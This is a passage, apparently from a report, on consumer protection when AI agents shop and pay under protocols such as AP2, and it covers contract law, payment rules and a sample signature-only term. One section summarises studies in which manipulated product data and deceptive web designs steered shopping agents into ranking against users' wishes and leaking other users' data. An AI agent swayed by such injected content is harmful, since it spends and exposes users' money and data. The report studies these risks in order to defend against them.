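### Valid signatures on manipulated purchases

All of these replies depend on the user and her agent receiving honest information. In their August 2026 analysis of AP2 v0.2, Aviv and colleagues concentrated on cases where the information is dishonest. Much of what shapes a purchase, including catalog data and messages between agents, lies outside the signed mandates, as does the text behind a terms link.

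They sort their 48 threats by what an attacker corrupts:

| What goes wrong | Threats | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Someone manipulates the agent's information or what the mandate means | 10 | 2 |
| A verifier attributes an action to the wrong party | 9 | 1 |
| The system trusts the wrong software or service | 13 | 3 |
| The parties' records of the transaction's state do not stay consistent | 9 | 1 |
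| The records do not identify who was responsible | 7 | 1 |

Three threats in the first row resemble the problem of hidden terms. An agent may fill gaps in the user's instructions without asking her, the on-screen summary may differ from the signed fields, or the screen and the verifier may receive different values. None is among the eight high-risk threats.

Hidden terms may still be a serious danger, because the score measures more than severity. It is the average of two ratings from 0 to 10, multiplied by 0.97. One rating is for conventional severity, and the other is for how much AI agents amplify the threat. For example, the threat of poisoned context before signing has ratings of 8.3 and 6.5 and scores 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0. A threat with the maximum severity of 10 and no amplification would score only 4.9. A silence clause can work without deceiving a model,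 so it would tend to score low under this method however much it cost the user.

The scores also assume that no defenses are in place, so they are more useful for deciding what to protect first than for predicting how often real purchases would go wrong.

A marketplace may appear as the merchant in the mandate and hide the smaller seller that set the terms and fees. A user who buys coffee there might sign an order linking to the marketplace's terms and later face a silence-means-agreement clause from a roaster not named in the order. A designer should require the signed order to identify the seller and list every set of terms that will apply.

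In an earlier study of AP2 v0.1, *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system in which Gemini 2.5 Flash ran all four agents. They asked it to find outdoor basketball shoes in 10 trials under normal conditions and 10 with manipulated product information. The manipulated product ranked first in all 10 manipulated trials and in none of the normal ones. In six of the manipulated trials, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for.

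In another 10 trials, the researchers tried to make the system reveal other users' data and succeeded twice. The signed mandates remained valid throughout. The user's signature can show that she approved the shoes on the screen, but not that the agent compared the options honestly before offering them.

Debi and colleagues tested one older model on one shopping task, so their percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The samples are also small, and two successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. But the explanation for the result does not depend on the exact rate, because a signature made after the agent has chosen a product cannot correct the choice.

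### Manipulative screens and hurried approvals

Agents also make mistakes on web pages designed to mislead. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy et al., 2025) tested six agents on mock shopping, streaming and news sites. When a site contained one manipulative design, the agents fell for it 41 percent of the time on average. In *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), a set of 700 web tasks, manipulative designs steered agents to the designer's intended outcome in more than 70 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible, so better models may not solve the problem by themselves. However, the models in these studies are no longer the newest.

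These experiments apply most directly when an agent shops on an ordinary website. An agent that receives its order as data fields through UCP never has to find and untick a box. The risk returns when an AP2 purchase fails and the agent is sent back to the roaster's website, where the roaster controls the layout and can put its silence clause behind a pre-ticked box. The agent should then bring in the user instead of clicking through the page on its own.

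People are not reliable readers either. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network whose terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and 98 percent missed that clause. A user who has just asked for coffee will probably not look harder for a sentence about price notices.

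Longer screens would not help much. Suppose an agent buys from five new sellers a week and each has 5,000 words of terms. At 250 words a minute, the user would need 100 minutes a week to read them all. In four seconds, slightly more than Kadaboina's median customer took, she could read about 17 words. A warning such as "Under this seller's terms, not answering a price notice counts as a yes" is short enough to read in that time, but a summary of the whole document is not.

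The warning should also be rare, because people learn to dismiss messages that appear on every purchase. If the order contains a hash of the terms, the trusted surface can record which terms the user has accepted or refused. It can then warn her only when the text is new, or when a change adds a clause that would treat her silence as agreement.

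## Making the signed mandate the only way to agree

Even if an agent rejects every silence clause it finds, the roaster may argue that the user agreed in some other way, such as through a friendly chat message from the agent. To prevent this, she needs a signature-only term, under which only a valid closed mandate can bind her. The roaster has to know about the term before the silence occurs.

### Why AP2's rule does not settle the debt

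AP2 governs how a checkout is completed, but it doesn't determine when two parties have a contract. A roaster that completes a sale without a Checkout Mandate violates the specification but doesn't necessarily break any promise to the user.

Contract law is less strict about form. Lord Sumption pointed out in the UK Supreme Court's *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018) that the common law sets no formal requirements for a simple contract. The exceptions now come from statutes. People can agree by email, over the phone or by their conduct, so the roaster may still try to prove that the user agreed without a mandate.

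The parties can set a stricter rule for themselves. Statutes already require a particular form for land sales and some consumer contracts, and Lord Sumption saw no reason in principle why parties could not impose a similar requirement on later changes to their contract.

### A sample term

No court has tested the following wording, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to local law:

> 1. Only a valid closed mandate can bind me to a purchase, a higher price or new terms.
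> 2. My agent may receive messages, refuse offers and cancel orders, but it cannot agree to anything for me in any other way.
> 3. Silence, a missed deadline, an automatic reply or continued use of a service means no.
> 4. Only a separate record that I sign on my trusted surface can change or waive this term.

The word "higher" in the term's first sentence lets the user accept a discount that the roaster offers by phone. If the term covered every price change, the roaster could use it to escape its own informal promises. The second sentence lets the agent refuse without a signature, since a user who had to sign every refusal would be worse off than before.

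The term does not repair loose limits, because a closed mandate that the agent signs under an open one is also valid.

### Testing the term on the stranger and the roaster

Suppose the stranger writes about its $18 plan despite having seen the term in the agent's public profile. The user would owe nothing for her silence even without the term, so the term mainly protects her against what her agent might write. If the agent answers "sounds good", the stranger already knows that only a mandate counts as agreement.

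The term is more useful against the roaster. If the coffee subscription has no clause about price changes, a roaster that received the term in March will struggle to argue in June that an unanswered email raised the price to $18.

But if the user accepted terms with a 48-hour silence clause two years ago, sending the signature-only term today only proposes a change to the contract. The roaster need not accept it, and she cannot treat the roaster's silence as a yes. She could ask the roaster to include the term in its next signed order, or cancel and subscribe again with the term in place from the start. Under US sales law (UCC section 2-209), an agreed change to a sale of goods is binding even if she gives nothing in return. The New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver* (2025) sets out that state's version.

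Advance notice also weakens two of the exceptions in section 69 of the Restatement. One applies only if the user intends her silence as acceptance, and a signed statement that her silence means no is strong evidence that she doesn't. The statement would also help her explain a log entry in which the agent wrote that the $18 plan was acceptable and needed no reply, because the roaster knew that the agent's opinion could not bind her.

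The other exception depends on whether the roaster could reasonably expect someone who did not want the offer to say so. Once the roaster knows that silence means no, it has no reason to take a missing reply as her agreement, even if the agent promptly declined every earlier upgrade.

Notice protects a user less if she takes the goods. If she drinks a new coffee knowing that it costs $18, a court may give more weight to that than to her earlier statement. Timing also matters, because a notice that reaches the roaster on Monday cannot affect what the roaster reasonably believed when the deadline passed on Sunday.

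### Prescribed acceptance and "subject to contract"

A person who makes an offer can decide how others may accept it. *The Acceptance*, a book chapter, gives the example of an offer to sell shares, which the buyer can accept only by providing a certified cheque for the price.

This rule fits the coffee example only partly, because the roaster makes the $18 offer and the user receives it. She is stating what her own silence means, not telling the roaster how to accept an offer from her. The cases are still a useful guide to wording, because courts hesitate to read a stated method of acceptance as the only one. According to *Part 4* (2012), a set of study notes on English contract law, another method is enough if it is no less convenient to the person making the offer, unless the offer clearly excludes it. A term that read "I accept by signed mandate" might therefore leave room for acceptance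 by chat, which the word "only" is meant to rule out.

A closer analogy is the phrase "subject to contract", which English negotiators use to keep discussions from binding them. Two companies can agree on every point under this label and still have no contract until they sign one. In *Rock Advertising*, Lord Briggs explained that the parties can drop the label by express agreement, but a court will infer that they dropped it only if the inference is necessary. The Court of Appeal applied the same approach in *Joanne Properties Limited v Moneything Capital Limited* (2020). According to New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2021), the court found no binding agreement because the parties had negotiated subject to contract. A different result would have required a formal contract or clear facts showing that they meant to remove the label.

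An agent could similarly add the label "subject to a signed mandate" to everything it writes. A reply such as "thank you, that works for us" would then be closer to a negotiator's provisional yes than to an acceptance. Ordinary code should add the label, because a language model might leave it out of an important message. The label has no effect when the agent sends no message, so the user also needs to give notice in advance.

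### Clauses that require signed changes

Many business contracts include a "no oral modification" clause, requiring any change to the contract to be made in a signed document. *Rock Advertising* decided whether English courts should enforce such a clause.

MWB ran serviced offices in central London and licensed space to Rock Advertising. Their agreement required a signed document for any change. By February 2012, Rock owed more than £12,000, and its director proposed a schedule that would spread the arrears over the rest of the term. The trial judge found that one of MWB's credit controllers, Natasha Evans, agreed to it by phone. Her boss rejected the schedule. MWB then locked Rock out and sued for the arrears.

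The trial judge held the new schedule invalid because nobody had signed it. An appeal court reversed him, reasoning that two parties who agree on a change orally also agree to drop the clause that forbids oral changes. Justice Cardozo of New York had made the same argument in 1919, writing that "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other."

The UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's result. Lord Sumption, with whom three of the other four justices agreed, held that such a clause makes oral changes invalid. He reasoned that the natural explanation for an oral change is that the parties overlooked the clause, not that they meant to abandon it. Lord Briggs reached the same result on narrower grounds. He thought the parties could drop the clause orally but would normally have to do so expressly.

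If an English court won't enforce a change that two people discussed and agreed, it has even less reason to enforce one that rests on an unanswered email. This inference assumes that the clause is already part of the contract, and it may not hold in other jurisdictions. Lord Sumption listed Australian and Canadian cases that follow Cardozo's view, and Lord Briggs said the majority's approach broke with a near-consensus among common-law courts internationally.

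For goods, US state statutes largely settle this question. Under section 2-209, if a signed agreement requires a signed writing for changes, the parties cannot change it any other way. Since June 3, 2026, New York's text has also allowed an "other signed record", which fits an electronic mandate well. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-209* still mentioned only a signed writing in January 2026. The difference may matter little in practice, because UETA generally lets an electronic record satisfy a writing requirement.

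The section applies only if the agreement itself is signed, and AP2 can supply the signatures. The user's mandate contains the hash of the roaster's signed order, so if the roaster includes the signature-only term in that order, both signatures cover it. A consumer must sign the term separately when it is on a form supplied by a merchant, so a marketplace that prints it in its sellers' standard conditions should ask the buyer for a separate signature. The section covers contracts for goods, so a signature-only term in a contract for a paid feed of coffee prices would need other legal authority.

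Article 29(2) of the CISG sets a similar rule for businesses that trade across borders. It enforces a clause that requires changes to be in writing, but a party can lose the right to rely on that clause through its own conduct (CISG-online, *Art. 29 CISG*). According to Hillman (1988), in *Article 29(2) of the United Nations Convention on Contracts*, this depends on whether the other side relied on that conduct.

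### Waiver, reliance and later conduct

The user can also lose the protection of her own term through waiver. People can waive a right, meaning give it up, by words or conduct without signing anything.

In one English dispute, a merchandising deal between Reveille and Anotech was not to bind Reveille until both companies had signed it. Fenwick Elliott's *Reveille Independent LLC v Anotech International (UK) Ltd* reports that Reveille apparently lost the original and never sent Anotech a signed copy. Both companies carried out the work anyway. When Anotech denied there was a contract, the trial judge held that performance went "a long way" toward proving acceptance. The judge also relied on Anotech's acknowledgment that it had to pay.

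The law firm EM Law (2019) explains that Anotech lost its appeal because Reveille had waived the signature requirement and the waiver did not prejudice Anotech. Reveille could waive the requirement because it was there to protect Reveille. In the coffee example, the term protects the user, so the danger is that she could waive it by her own conduct.

Suppose she pays three $18 invoices by bank transfer, with no mandate. The roaster can argue that she waived the signature requirement, and she may be unable to recover the extra $24. Under Section 2-209, however, a party who has waived a requirement can usually restore it for future deliveries by giving reasonable notice. She could write that from month four she will again pay more than $10 only under a signed mandate. The notice would fail if it were unjust to the roaster, for example because the roaster had relied on her payments and bought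 a year's supply of a rarer bean for her plan.

English law handles reliance mainly through estoppel, which stops a person from going back on what she has led someone else to believe. Lord Sumption said that using estoppel against a signed-change clause requires at least words or conduct that unequivocally represent the change as valid despite its informality, and something more than the informal promise itself. Rock's few steps under the new schedule were not enough.

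An agent that never opened an email has not made an unequivocal representation, so 48 hours of silence should not waive the term. A message from the user such as "the new price is fine, don't bother with a mandate" comes much closer to being one, especially if the roaster then ships the more expensive coffee.

Urgent changes are riskier. Lord Briggs thought a court might infer an agreement to drop the clause if the new arrangement had to start before anyone could sign it. Suppose the user phones the roaster to ask for a $15 express delivery that afternoon. If the roaster sends a driver at once, the user will have trouble arguing that she owes nothing because she never signed. The agent should request a mandate even for a rushed order, since approving one on a phone takes seconds.

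The fourth sentence of the sample term requires a signature for a waiver, but it cannot rule out every unsigned waiver because, as Cardozo observed, people can also waive a ban on oral waivers. The sentence makes a waiver harder to prove, but the user still has to act consistently with the signature requirement.

### What an agent appears to have authority to do

Under the rule of apparent (or ostensible) authority, an agent can bind the person it represents even when it disobeys that person's instructions. The rule applies when the person's own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority.

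*Rock Advertising* shows why a company's internal limits are weak protection on their own. The trial judge found that Evans had ostensible authority to agree to the new schedule, although her boss later rejected it. An internal rule that only the boss could approve such changes would therefore probably not have protected MWB. A clause in its contract with Rock did. Lord Sumption said one legitimate reason for such clauses is that they make it easier for companies to enforce their internal limits on who may agree to changes.

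A user who tells her coffee agent never to pay more than $12, without telling the roaster, is in a similar position. The agent places orders and moves delivery dates for a year, then writes to the roaster, "yes, please switch us to the $18 plan." Apparent authority would apply to a program only by analogy, but a court could reach much the same result by treating the message as the user's own. If the roaster has seen the second sentence of the sample term, it cannot reasonably believe that the message is enough to agree to the new plan.

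The public term only has to cover how the agent can bind the user, so she can still hide her price limit from the roaster.

A notice is still weaker than a clause in a contract. Lord Briggs thought that Rock's director and Evans were probably both unaware of the clause that decided their case, but it applied anyway because their companies had agreed to it. The effect of a notice outside a contract depends much more on what the seller knew or should have known.

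### The seller's counter-term

A roaster that dislikes the signature-only term can answer with its own: "By processing this order you accept that silence is consent."

If a stranger puts this line in an email, it has no more effect than the stranger's original deadline. The stranger is trying to get consent to the silence rule through a rule the user never accepted.

The line is more dangerous in the roaster's next signed order for a $10 bag. When the agent signs the closed mandate for the coffee, the roaster gets a valid closed mandate for an order that contains the new rule, which is what the first sentence of the sample term requires. As Lord Briggs noted, nobody doubts that parties can remove a signed-change clause by a signed change.

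The word "separate" in the fourth sentence is meant to prevent this. It is borrowed from section 2-209, which requires a consumer to sign certain terms on a merchant's form separately. Neither an ordinary mandate for a bag of coffee nor a mandate signed with the agent's key would meet this requirement. The roaster would have to present the change by itself on the user's trusted surface, where she could refuse it and still buy the coffee.

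The roaster may respond that its order contains the later terms and that the agent accepted them. English law has traditionally looked for an offer and an acceptance that match. Lord Denning proposed a more flexible approach in the 1970s, but the House of Lords rejected it in 1979 (Stone, 2012, *Forming Contracts without Offer and Acceptance*). According to the study notes in *Part 4*, when two businesses exchange conflicting standard terms, the "last shot" usually wins, meaning that the contract is on the terms that one side sent last and the other then accepted, often by performing.

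The sequence of an AP2 purchase favors the roaster because its terms come last. The agent assembles a cart, the roaster replies with a signed order that includes its counter-term, and the agent signs. If the user's mandate repeated the signature-only term, the mandate would be the last document before the roaster completed the sale. But the mandate also contains the hash of the whole order, including the counter-term, so the user would have signed two contradictory rules. It is hard to predict how a court would handle the contradiction. In the United States, UCC section 2-207 gives less weight to which form came last.

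Neither side can solve the problem by adding "our terms prevail", because the other side can add it too. The agent's safest course is to send the order back unsigned and ask for one without the counter-term. A roaster that wants the $10 sale may agree. If the roaster refuses, the user can buy her coffee somewhere else.

### Where the term could appear

The sample term could appear in several places, and different people would have to agree to it in each. The comparison below is an inference from how these arrangements generally work.

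| Place | Who has to agree | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's mandate | The user, and each merchant that is to support the term | A signed record that the roaster receives with an order | A stranger never receives it |
| The agent's public profile | The user and the company that runs the agent | Notice to any seller that reads it, including a stranger | It cannot override an existing contract |
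| The merchant's platform agreement | The platform and every merchant that joins | A promise from each merchant before it sells anything | The user is not a party and may be unable to enforce it |
| Payment network rules | The network, card issuers and merchants' banks, which pass the rules on to merchants | Grounds for refusing or reversing a charge | The roaster can still claim a debt |
| A statute | The legislature | A rule for every seller, whether or not it agreed | It takes years and stops at the border |

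AP2's checks would not enforce a signature-only term placed in a mandate. A merchant evaluates a constraint when it receives a closed mandate, and a silent agent sends none. The term would therefore serve only as notice and evidence, and even for that the developer has to make sure that the merchant can read it. AP2 lets an agent hide parts of an open mandate and requires it to reveal only the parts that a merchant needs for its checks. If the developer lets the agent hide the signature-only term, the roaster it is meant to inform might never see it. The definition of the new constraint should therefore make the term permanently visible.

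A public profile is easier to set up because no seller has to agree to it. The company that runs the agent should keep dated versions of the profile. The agent should also send the term directly to each seller the user deals with, since a seller can plausibly claim that it never looked at the profile.

Platform agreements could bind thousands of sellers at once to treat a signed mandate as the only way a buyer can agree. Courts sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract made for her benefit, so the agreement should state that buyers may enforce this term. A marketplace that also sells its own coffee has less reason to adopt the term, and nothing would prevent it from writing the opposite rule.

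Card networks can require merchants to show a mandate before collecting a payment from an agent. This would strengthen the wallet's refusal to release $18, but a network's rules govern payments between its members and do not determine what the user owes under her coffee subscription.

A statute would remove the weakness that all the private versions share. Lord Briggs distinguished formalities that parties impose on themselves, which they can always agree to abandon, from those that a legislature imposes, which only the legislature can lift. If a law required a consumer's signature for any price increase, the roaster could not override it with a counter-term, and the user could not waive it by approving an order too quickly.

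## Closing payment routes that need no new signature

A signature-only term gives the user a better argument about what she owes, but it doesn't stop a roaster that has her card details from charging her $18 before any dispute. AP2 checks only the payments that go through it. A designer therefore has to check whether any other way the seller could collect would still work if the agent did nothing.

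### Charges on a stored card

With a stored card, it matters who starts the payment. J.P. Morgan's *Recurring payments*, a guide for merchants, calls a payment cardholder-initiated if the cardholder triggers it, for example by placing an order or logging in to pay a bill. With recurring payments, the customer makes the first payment and thereby authorizes the later ones, which the merchant initiates automatically.

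Suppose the user entered her card details when she subscribed at $10. On Sunday evening, the roaster's billing software requests $18 instead. The agent has no part in this payment, so its silence can't block the charge. The card issuer could decline it, but $18 from a roaster that charges the card every month doesn't look like fraud. Getting a new card may not help either, because the card networks run services that send new card details to merchants.

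AP2 also uses the term "merchant-initiated charge" for the ordinary step in which a merchant collects the money for a purchase that the user has mandated. Software that blocked every charge with this label would block legitimate AP2 purchases. The block should apply to charges made to stored payment details without a mandate.

### Direct debit in Europe

European direct debit already lets a seller collect a changed amount from a customer who says nothing. Under the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) scheme for consumers, the customer signs one mandate that identifies her own bank account and the seller. The standard form doesn't set a maximum amount. The seller must tell her the amount and date of each debit at least 14 calendar days ahead, unless they have agreed on a different period. If she does nothing, the seller's bank collects the money from her bank, which doesn't have to check the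 mandate first.

A roaster in Cologne that raises its price from €10 to €18 can collect the new price by direct debit from a customer who never read the notice. She can stop the debit until the end of the business day before it is due. After the debit, she has eight weeks to get the full €18 back from her bank without giving a reason. If she never authorized the debit, she must report it promptly once she knows about it, and within 13 months at the latest.

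An eight-week refund period is short for a monthly payment. If the roaster collects €18 on June 1, July 1 and August 1, and the customer notices on August 20, she can automatically recover only the July and August payments, because the refund period for the June debit ended on July 27. A refund also doesn't cancel the debt. She still owes at least the old price for the coffee she received, and the roaster can still claim €18.

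A café may have less protection because SEPA's scheme for businesses gives no refund for an authorized debit. However, the payer's bank must check the mandate before it pays.

EU Regulation 260/2012 also lets consumers tell their bank in advance to cap the amount or frequency of a direct debit, block a particular seller, or accept debits only from sellers they name. With a €10 cap, the €18 debit fails even if nobody opens the notice.

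A SEPA mandate works much like an open mandate with no maximum amount. Consumers can tolerate this largely because they can easily reverse a debit. An agent payment system that copied the single signature but not the refund would lack the protection that helps a user whose agent missed the notice.

Some new systems use a single signature with tighter limits. Reap, a payments company, is testing recurring purchases in which one passkey approval covers every later charge. The user approves a maximum per charge, a merchant, a payment frequency and a validity period. As with an AP2 limit, a price increase within the maximum could still go through.

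### Invoices and debt collection

A roaster that doesn't have the user's payment details can only send an invoice, and no money moves until somebody pays it. Silence is therefore safe unless an agent with authority to pay bills pays the invoice automatically. Such an agent should compare each invoice with the last price the user approved and dispute any difference.

If the user doesn't pay, the roaster may pass the claim to a debt collector. Under the US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, if she disputes the debt in writing within 30 days of the collector's notice, the collector must stop collecting until it sends her verification. If she doesn't dispute it, the collector may assume the debt is valid, but the act forbids courts to treat her silence as an admission that she owes the money.

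Silence is much more dangerous once the roaster goes to court. A US court can enter a default judgment against a defendant who never answers, and the roaster may then be able to take the money from her wages or bank account. In Germany, a creditor can obtain a payment order without the court examining whether the debt exists, and the debtor has two weeks to object. If she misses that deadline, the creditor can request an enforceable order.

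A signed mandate for $10 doesn't help the user if nobody presents it in her defense when a seller sues. The agent should therefore immediately send her anything that appears to come from a court or debt collector. She should also give sellers a postal address that she checks herself, since an LLM might file a court letter with the price notices.

### Prepaid balances and deposits

With a prepaid balance, the seller already has the money. Suppose the user loads $60 into an account with the roaster, enough for six bags at $10. After the price change, the roaster deducts $18 a month, so the balance pays for three bags and leaves $6. No bank, card network or wallet checks these deductions. An AP2 mandate could cover the $60 payment, but it wouldn't control how the roaster used the balance.

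The balance limits the loss unless the account is topped up automatically from a stored card. In that case, the roaster can keep collecting until someone turns off the top-ups or removes the card.

A deposit creates a similar problem. If the roaster holds $90 against the return of a grinder, it could keep $54 of that to cover three disputed $18 bags. The user would then have to pursue the roaster to get the money back. A small balance and a written rule about what the seller may deduct protect the user better than a signature on the top-up.

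### What payment law counts as consent

A bank's duty to reverse a charge depends partly on whether the payer authorized it. Under Article 64 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. Consent can cover one payment or a series, and must take the form the payer and her payment provider agreed on. She can give it through the seller, as customers do when they sign a direct debit mandate.

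The user and her bank or wallet agree on what form consent to a payment takes, so the roaster can't decide on its own that 48 hours of silence counts as consent. But it can argue that she consented to the $18 charge when she first subscribed.

If a user agreed only to a monthly charge of €10, she has not consented to a charge of €18, and her bank must normally refund it by the end of the business day after she reports it. If she agreed to pay "the current price" each month, the €18 charge may be authorized even though she never saw the new price. Banks generally apply PSD2's strong authentication checks, such as a fingerprint on a registered phone, when she sets up the series of payments, but not when the seller starts a later charge.

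Article 76 may entitle her to a refund of a charge that she authorized in this open-ended way. It covers payments initiated through the seller if the authorization didn't specify an exact amount and the charge was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. Her past spending counts, so two years of €10 charges would support her claim. The roaster would argue that its email told her what to expect. She must ask for the refund within eight weeks, and her provider then has 10 business days to refund her or explain its refusal.

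She can also withdraw her consent to the whole series. Any later payment in the series is then unauthorized, although she may still owe the roaster under the coffee contract.

The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, but it applies only after a transition period, so PSD2 still governs payments in late 2026. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept the requirement that the payer give permission. It would also have given consumers the same refund rights for merchant-initiated card charges as for direct debits. The proposal changed during the negotiations, so a designer should check the final text before relying on that refund.

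In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A recurring transfer needs a written authorization that the consumer has signed or "similarly authenticated", so an unanswered email isn't enough. If the amount changes, the seller or the bank must send written notice at least 10 days before the transfer, so the roaster's 48 hours would be too short. The consumer can stop a transfer by telling her bank at least three business days before it is due.

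But if the original authorization allows the amount to vary, Regulation E works much like SEPA. The roaster can send a proper 10-day notice and collect $18 unless the user acts.

If she authorized only $10, she can report the $18 transfer as unauthorized. But the definition covers transfers by someone without actual authority from which the consumer "receives no benefit", and the roaster will point out that she got her coffee. She might do better to report an incorrect transfer, which her bank must also investigate. Either way, she should notify the bank within 60 days after it sends the statement that first shows the charge. Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which has a similar 60-day period for billing errors.

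### How agent payment protocols compare

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent requires a signature for every purchase. Mastercard's overview of draft version 0.1, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), describes two ways to approve a purchase. In "Immediate" mode, the buyer signs the final order and payment with a key on her device, and her approval lasts about 15 minutes. In "Autonomous" mode, she signs a set of limits and the agent signs each final purchase, as with an AP2 open mandate.

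Those limits last between 24 hours and 30 days, so a year of coffee would need at least 13 approvals. This is inconvenient, but it brings the user back to a signing screen about once a month. The agent's signature on a purchase lasts only about five minutes. A roaster that gets no reply has no signature from the buyer or her agent.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol doesn't require the buyer's cryptographic signature. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer saves a card in ChatGPT and checks out there. OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment processor with an "allowance", which sets the maximum amount, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. The processor returns a payment token with those limits, and OpenAI forwards it to the merchant.

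Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* specification lists a signature on OpenAI's request to the processor, but none by the buyer. In effect, the processor relies on OpenAI to report her approval honestly. However, the specification supports only a `one_time` allowance for the token, so a roaster that follows the rules can't use May's token to collect for June.

Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent limits a shared payment token to one seller, sets a maximum amount and an expiry time, and can revoke the token at any time. But one charge doesn't necessarily use up the token. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*, the status `consumed` means that the token has reached its amount limit. The agent should therefore match the limit to the price of the order, as Stripe recommends.

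*Shared Payment Tokens*, a guide from the billing company Orb, describes a recurring token that a seller can charge several times within its limit. Orb's software can store the token and use it automatically when the seller issues an invoice. If the coffee token allows $20 a month, the roaster can issue an $18 invoice and collect it without any action by the agent, but a limit of $10 a month would block the charge.

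The seller's billing software determines what happens after a token fails. Orb doesn't try another payment method, because that would bypass the token's limits. But if the seller deletes the token from the customer's account, Orb returns to the customer's default payment method. Lago, another billing company, also looks for another method when there is no token, but if the token is expired or exhausted, the payment fails. A user with an old card on file may therefore be safer if the seller keeps an expired token instead of deleting it.

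A token can also lead to a new stored card. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* describes a `setup_future_usage` field, which signals an intention to save the payment method for later. An agent making a single purchase should leave this field empty. Worldpay currently avoids this problem by restricting delegated tokens to guest card payments and barring merchants from creating a stored Worldpay token from them.

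Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps a merchant recognize a legitimate agent. The agent signs its request, and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key. Visa also describes signatures for recognizing the consumer and for payment. Customers set spending limits and conditions through Visa's wider program, Intelligent Commerce. Checking an agent's requests doesn't stop the merchant from starting a charge itself when the agent stays silent.

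x402 is a protocol for payments over the web, named after the HTTP status code "402 Payment Required". A server responds to a request with its price. In the basic "exact" scheme, the buyer's wallet signs a transfer of that amount to that recipient, usually in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Each signed transfer contains a time limit and a number that works only once, so the seller can't collect twice with it. But blockchain payments have no chargeback system like the one for cards, which makes a mistaken signature harder to undo.

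Support for x402 doesn't guarantee a new signature for every charge, though. Nevermined has published an extension that uses card delegations with spending limits and the payment processor's ability to charge a card while the customer is away. One approval under such a delegation can cover several later charges.

MPP's subscription option allows repeat charges, but only at the fixed price the buyer authorized. An end date is optional, and without one the roaster could keep collecting $10 until someone cancels the authorization.

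| Design | What the buyer signs | What the token or authorization permits | Can the seller charge again without a new act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Intent, Immediate | The final order and payment | One purchase within about 15 minutes | No |
| Verifiable Intent, Autonomous | Limits and the agent's key | Purchases that the agent signs within the limits | No, the agent must sign each one |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, one-time token | No cryptographic signature; she approves in ChatGPT | One checkout at one merchant, up to a maximum | No |
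| Stripe recurring token | No buyer signature in the token itself | Charges by one seller, up to a limit | Yes, within the limit |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs requests; the buyer sets limits separately | Depends on the payment credential | Depends on the payment credential |
| x402, exact scheme | The amount and recipient, through her wallet | One transfer | No |
| MPP subscription | A fixed amount and billing period | One charge per period | Yes, at the same price |

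A "no" in the last column applies only to payments made under that design. None of these protocols appears to cancel a card or direct debit that the roaster already has on file, so the user has to deal with those separately.

### A procedure for closing the routes

The user should first list every seller that can already collect from her. One month of bank statements isn't enough, because an annual subscription may appear only once a year. The list should also include prepaid balances and any automatic top-ups. She can then take four steps:

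1. **Use a single-use token for each purchase.** The token should name the seller, match the total and expire soon after checkout. The agent can request a new one for each monthly order, which means that the agent decides when to buy again. Subscription Insider contrasts this with an ordinary subscription, where the merchant schedules the next charge. The cost is extra work and more failures. Ten monthly subscriptions need 120 new tokens a year, and if the user approves each one in person, at 15 seconds each, that takes half an hour. If she doesn't respond or the agent is offline, the coffee doesn't arrive.

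2. **Leave no payment details with the seller.** She should ask the roaster to delete her card and cancel any direct debit with both the roaster and her bank. For new purchases, the agent should check out as a guest and refuse to save the card. She loses the convenience of a saved checkout and perhaps a discount for automatic payment. Some sellers won't start a subscription at all without a card on file.

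3. **Block merchant-initiated charges.** She can ask her card issuer to stop recurring charges from the roaster, or give the agent a separate virtual card that closes after one payment. Before relying on a block, the designer should test whether it also stops charges made with updated card details. A block on her main card could interrupt her phone service or insurance, so it is usually better to block one seller at a time. The block doesn't end the coffee contract, and the roaster may add late fees to unpaid bills. She should therefore cancel the subscription too, or keep paying the $10 she agrees she owes.

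4. **Turn on alerts for every charge.** The bank should send them directly to the user's phone, because an alert in the agent's inbox could go unread like the roaster's notice. Alerts should include running totals as well as single payments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives an example in which three $70 purchases may comply with the buyer's instructions but a fourth exceeds her monthly limit. The cost is interruption, and a user who gets 30 alerts a week may stop reading them. An alert also arrives after the charge, so it helps only if she can still get the money back.

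The steps suit a coffee subscription because a missed delivery does little harm. An interrupted payment for electricity or health insurance could harm her far more than an unnoticed price increase. For those bills, she may be better off with a direct debit capped slightly above the usual amount, an alert for each payment and an eight-week refund period than with a new signature every month.

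## Weighing the cost of requiring an active choice

Requiring a new signature for each payment prevents unwanted charges, but it can stop a payment the user wanted. No published study appears to have measured this trade-off for AI agents. The best evidence comes from ordinary subscriptions, where researchers and regulators have changed what happens when a subscriber does nothing.

### What happens when a card expires

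When a bank replaces a customer's card, the customer usually has to give each subscription service the new card details, or the payments stop. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used these card replacements to find out how many people keep paying only because they never get around to canceling.

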